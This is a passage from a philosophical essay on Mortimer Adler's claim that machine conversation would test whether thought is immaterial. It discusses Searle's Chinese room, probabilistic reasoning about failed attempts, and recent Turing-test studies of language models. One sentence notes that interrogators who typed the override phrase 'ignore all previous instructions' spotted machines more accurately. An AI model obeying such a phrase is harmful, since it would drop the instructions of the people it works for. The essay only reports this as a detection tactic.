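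That same year, Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs from examples. It could handle many verbs it had not met in training, and at one stage it added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as children do. These were errors of the kind Adler had wanted from a machine in 1967, ones that mechanical defects don't wholly explain. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network learned the past tense badly and that its resemblance to children owed much to the order in which it received the verbs. Forming past tenses is also much simpler than conversation. Still, these experiments bore most directly on Adler's forecast, because it was about machines that learn. Adler lists learning among the accomplishments of computers but does not say how any of them did it.

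### Searle's Chinese room

The most serious omission for the test itself is an argument from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to pass back other characters. His answers are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker, but Searle says he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so he concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding.

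If Searle is right, a machine could pass Adler's test without any conceptual thought. Its success would then not weaken the direct argument, and Adler would have no reason to admit error. In 1967 he had treated speech as equally good evidence of conceptual thought in a robot and in a person. But Searle can accept speech as good evidence in other people and reject it in a machine, because we also know that other people have brains like ours and learned to speak much as we did.

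The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics think this begs the question, because the man may now be running a system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. In the January 1990 issue of *Scientific American*, Searle extended his argument to learning networks by imagining a gym full of English speakers who pass signals to one another like the units of a network. Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue that no single neuron understands English either, though the whole brain does.

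An immaterialist could use Searle's argument to dismiss a successful machine, but Searle wasn't an immaterialist. He held that brains produce understanding through their biology, and that an artificial system with the same causal powers could understand too. On this view, a purely material system can think conceptually, but running a program isn't enough to make it do so. Adler overlooked this possibility when he told Buckley that if the brain were the organ of thought, the technologists could build their machine.

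### How much a failure proves

Adler was willing to accept a test that could refute him but not the materialists, which Economos called "no small gift" to them. In 1990 Adler still holds that each failed attempt counts in his favor, and he hopes that enough failures will persuade materialists that he is right.

Suppose you start out thinking that immaterialism is 50 percent likely. If it's true, every attempt fails. If it's false, a machine can pass, but each attempt still fails with probability *q*. After *n* failures, the probability of immaterialism is

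1 / (1 + *q*ⁿ).

If *q* is 90 percent, ten failures raise the probability from 50 percent to about 74 percent. If *q* is 99 percent, ten failures raise it only to about 53 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 28 failures in the first case and 293 in the second. If the machines are so primitive that they have no chance of succeeding, *q* is 100 percent and the probability stays at 50 percent however many times they fail. This is why the warning Adler dropped about the size of the hardware matters.

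The calculation also treats each attempt as independent of the others. But ten machines built on the same inadequate method may provide hardly more evidence than one. And if each machine does better than the last, a materialist can reasonably expect later ones to have a better chance.

In this example, one success lowers the probability of immaterialism to zero, as Adler promised, but that assumes no machine could pass without conceptual thought. Suppose instead that an attempt has a 1 percent chance of passing even if immaterialism is true, because good conversation doesn't require understanding, and a 10 percent chance if it's false. One success then lowers the probability of immaterialism from 50 percent to about 9 percent, which would be strong evidence against Adler but not a refutation.

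Machines' failures to converse as people do are also limited as evidence for immaterialism. Someone might hold that the brain is sufficient for conceptual thought but that no computer could converse as people do, perhaps because conversation requires a living body. Failure is just as certain on this view as on immaterialism, so no number of failures can favor one over the other. If the two views start out equally likely, failures alone can never raise the probability of immaterialism above 50 percent.

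## After 1990: Adler's last statements and machines that converse

In *A Philosophical Problem to Be Solved*, Adler (1993) asks his readers for help with a puzzle about human beings that he admits he can't solve. The short essay appeared in *The Great Ideas Today*, a Britannica annual that he edited. He repeats that we can't think without our brains but don't think with them. He mentions machines only once, when he groups people who are "optimistic about artificial intelligence machines" with the materialists, and he doesn't mention the conversation test.

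### The puzzle of inherited genius

Some people are much better at conceptual thought than others. High ability runs in families, and mathematical gifts appear in children too young for training to explain them, which suggests that the gifts are genetic. But Adler held that genes, being material, can have only material effects. If the intellect is immaterial, parents can't pass on a superior one through their genes. Adler considered whether God causes the difference, but objected that this doesn't explain why it seems hereditary.

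Adler also claimed that Einstein's brain was no heavier than other people's and no different in structure, and he took this as a reason to think that brains alone can't explain genius. This is weak evidence, because brains of similar weight can differ in how their neurons connect, just as two computers of the same model weigh the same even if one has a much better chess program. In 1985, Marian Diamond and her colleagues had also reported that one region of Einstein's brain had unusually many glial cells, which support neurons, per neuron. Adler doesn't mention this finding, though critics have questioned the study's methods.

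The annual offered a set of the *Great Books* for the best solution, and about thirty readers sent one in. Robert Kohn, a lawyer at the software company Borland, won. Kohn (1994), in *Mind and Brain*, distinguishes having a power from exercising it. He argues that everyone has the same immaterial power of conceptual thought, but that we need our brains to exercise it, and some people are born with brains better suited to this. A gifted child therefore inherits a better brain, not a better intellect. Aquinas had given a similar answer, which Adler quotes in his essay. Kohn's answer also fits Adler's comparison of the brain to a reading lamp, since a brighter lamp only helps the reader to read.

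In a note on the prize, the editor called Kohn's answer "not entirely successful" and said "a certain mystery" remained. According to an archivist's note in a later reprint, Adler preferred the entry by Max Weismann but thought choosing a close associate would look like favoritism. Weismann had argued that only an immaterial being such as God could cause an immaterial power. He and Adler had founded the center that published the reprint, so the archivist's note doesn't come from a neutral source.

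Kohn solves the puzzle, but his solution makes immaterialism harder to test. He describes a patient who, after a stroke, could copy a drawing of St. Paul's Cathedral but couldn't recognize it as a building. Even if neuroscientists prove that the brain directly affects our rational powers, Kohn says, immaterialism "stands unaffected", because the brain would affect only how we exercise them. Every difference between a good thinker and a bad one could then come from the brain, while the intellect contributed something that is the same in everyone. Studies of the brain couldn't show whether the intellect contributed anything, but a conversing machine might, because it would converse without an intellect.

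### Machines take the test

Adler died in 2001, long before any machine could hold a general conversation. Large language models can now do so. They are much bigger relatives of the learning networks he left out of his 1990 book. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of connection strengths until it is good at predicting the next word in a vast collection of text. They then train it further to answer people helpfully, but nobody writes its replies in advance.

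Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used nearly the same arrangement that Adler's book describes. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Across 1,023 games with students and online volunteers, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, so they could recognize a poor imitation. In a second experiment with 15-minute conversations, LLaMa again scored 56 percent, and GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, scored 59 percent.

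Adler wanted the questioner reduced to guessing, and strictly speaking, interrogators who are wrong 73 percent of the time aren't guessing. If they had reversed their answers, they would have been right almost three times in four. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a paper on AI copies of particular people, defines a measure that allows for this. If a judge is right in a fraction *a* of the trials, the judge's distinguishing advantage is

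|2*a* − 1|.

This measure is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right or always wrong. It is about 0.46 for GPT-4.5 and 0.13 for LLaMa, so LLaMa was closer to Adler's literal standard. GPT-4.5 evidently differed from the human players in ways that interrogators noticed but misread. Still, Adler could hardly have claimed victory on the grounds that people kept mistaking the machine for the human being.

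Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. They set no time limit, and 36 of their 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. They suggest that other researchers' time limits may explain why machines passed. Their own data don't support this very well, because their games averaged about 14 minutes, close to the 15 minutes in Jones and Bergen's second experiment, and longer games didn't produce significantly more correct answers.

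The choice of model and its instructions seem a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and Temtsin and colleagues told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences. Jones and Bergen told their successful models to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 passed as the human in only 36 percent of games. The older GPT-4o, which they tested only without the persona, passed in 21 percent, no better than ELIZA.

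### How close this comes to Adler's conditions

Adler's test uses printed text, as all these experiments did. Machines have done worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges who listened to spoken dialogues classified about 73 percent of them correctly. But Adler put his machine behind a screen so that its voice and appearance wouldn't matter.

He also required a machine that starts with very little and learns the rest. Language models largely fit this requirement. Their connection strengths are random before training, and they make errors even when nothing is wrong with the hardware, such as inventing a book that doesn't exist. But they need far more text than any child hears or reads. The persona instructions are a more serious worry, because a person had to tell the machine how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models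 can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that requires.

A Finnish experiment reduces this worry. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as a person, and added only that its answers should be about as long as the human player's. They expected Finnish judges to detect the model, since models have less Finnish than English to learn from. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer 23 times, but were right only twice. With so few judges, though, the result can't rule out that people would identify the human about two times in three.

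Adler's questioner may raise any subject. Jones and Bergen allowed this, but their interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Those who typed something strange, or a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", were the most accurate. Questions about human experiences worked poorly, perhaps because people have written so much about such experiences. But Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A determined questioner with a specialty might therefore do much better than Jones and Bergen's interrogators.

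The largest difference is in length. Adler's imagined sea voyage includes 120 hours of conversation, 480 times as long as a 15-minute test. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but a typical judge asked only about five questions.

In the experiment closest to Adler's voyage, reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people texted with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They didn't know that one partner was an AI agent, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A few had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that the agent was human, even when it forgot someone's name. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which.

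The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, since people who know there was a machine may reinterpret odd moments as signs of it. But that doesn't explain why participants chose the right partner. If the two had been indistinguishable, at least 20 correct answers would have occurred by chance about once in 16,500 trials. In Adler's version, the questioner knows from the start that one partner is a machine, so this agent would probably have failed. It was also an early system whose makeshift memory relied on daily summaries and the last 20 messages. Later models may do better.

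Over two months, the person in the next deck chair would also become familiar. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine could imitate someone the judges already knew. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and asked 20 friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. Thirteen succeeded, which is not significantly better than chance in a group that small. But each chat lasted ten minutes at most, and the rules set the topic and discouraged personal questions.

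Brunet knows of no published study in which judges talked with an AI copy of a person for weeks or months, and none of the experiments described here tested an invented character for nearly that long. He expects that judges would eventually recognize a machine if nothing that happens to it has lasting consequences. For instance, it might hold no grudges or take its promises too lightly. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to run the long test that doesn't depend on Adler's argument about concepts.

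### Leaps of insight

Adler also said in 1990 that machines lack the kind of insight that comes without prior logical thought. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits. People chose the problems, and DeepMind gave its model general advice on how to approach them, but nobody supplied the ideas for the individual proofs.

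Logic determines which steps are valid but not which of them will lead to a proof, and the organizers look for problems that routine methods won't solve. Finding a proof therefore takes more than the logic Adler had already granted to machines, though he might disagree. The models had learned from a great many earlier problems, as he might point out, but so had the contestants. If he insisted that no result reached by reasoning counts as a leap, he would exclude a great deal of human mathematics too.

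### What Adler's defenders can say

A defender of Adler's view can fairly say that the tests have been much shorter than he asked for. This reply is consistent with his promise to concede, but it means that the next longer test could refute his position. The defender should therefore say in advance what length would be enough.

The defender also needs to explain why length matters. Adler's earlier reason, that nobody can prepare answers to every possible question, doesn't apply to a machine that learns. If a model is recognized as a machine in the fifth week because it has forgotten the second, its memory is at fault. Adler regarded memory as a bodily power, so the failure would be very little evidence that the machine lacked concepts.

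Another defense is that conversation was the wrong criterion. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, not its intelligence directly. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) presents Turing's game as a way to illustrate an argument rather than as a practical exam. The Vatican's note on artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), treats the Turing test as an example of judging intelligence by task performance, which leaves out much of human experience, including emotions and moral and religious sensibilities.

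These are reasonable doubts about the test, but Adler can't easily use them. He offered conversation as a practical challenge, whatever Turing intended, and he relied on speech as his evidence that humans think conceptually and other animals don't. If fluent speech is poor evidence of thought in a machine, his defenders have to explain why it is good evidence in people. They can borrow Searle's answer that other people have brains like ours, but that answer makes the brain more important, which is awkward for an immaterialist.

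Segersven and Henttonen add that critics who dismiss a successful machine as a surface mimic underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. People normally need years in a community to pass as members of it, so the machine's skill is impressive, though a defender can still deny that the skill involves understanding.

The remaining defense is that the direct argument holds whatever machines do. If concepts can't exist in matter, then even a machine that converses perfectly has no concepts. Feser and Ross can say this without giving anything up, because their arguments never depended on a forecast about machines. Adler would have to withdraw his promise and stop counting failed machines in his favor, because if success isn't evidence about whether the intellect is immaterial, failure isn't either. His case would then rest entirely on the direct argument, which still has the gap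 between what a thought is and what it is about.

A religious reader may be willing to accept that consequence. Van Ornum (2010), writing for the Catholic magazine *America*, repeated Adler's list of four doctrines that an intelligent machine would threaten and called the ideas behind them central to the Catechism. In the comments, he wondered whether Adler had "staked everything on the wrong hand of cards". Adler chose to make these doctrines depend on the work of engineers, but a Catholic who rejects conversation as the criterion doesn't have to.

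### What a materialist can say

A materialist can apply Adler's 1967 reasoning to language models. They learned to use language, and nobody added an immaterial factor to them, so if they converse as we do, matter is enough for conceptual thought.

The materialist already has relevant evidence. Adler's best example of conceptual thought was the child who learns what "kindergarten" means from a description alone. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI told the language model GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast. It then wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". The researchers had invented the word for the experiment, so the model couldn't have learned its meaning in training.

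An immaterialist could answer that the model learned from text written by people, and so only rearranges what human intellects have produced. This is a better objection than the claim that programmers write the replies. But children also learn language from other people, and Adler expressly allowed his robot to have teachers. The immaterialist would need to show that the machine's use of new words depends on human thought in some way that a child's doesn't.

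A materialist could conclude from a successful machine that matter is enough for conversation, but not that our brains produce thought the way the machine does. The machine would still remove Adler's main practical reason for expecting that something besides matter is necessary. Materialists who agree with Searle can't use the machine against Adler in this way, because they think a machine could converse perfectly and understand nothing.

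Materialists still risk less than Adler did, because they can blame the technology if a model fails on a long voyage. Their position would be stronger if they named a result that would count against it, such as repeated failure by machines with reliable memories and as much time to learn as they need.
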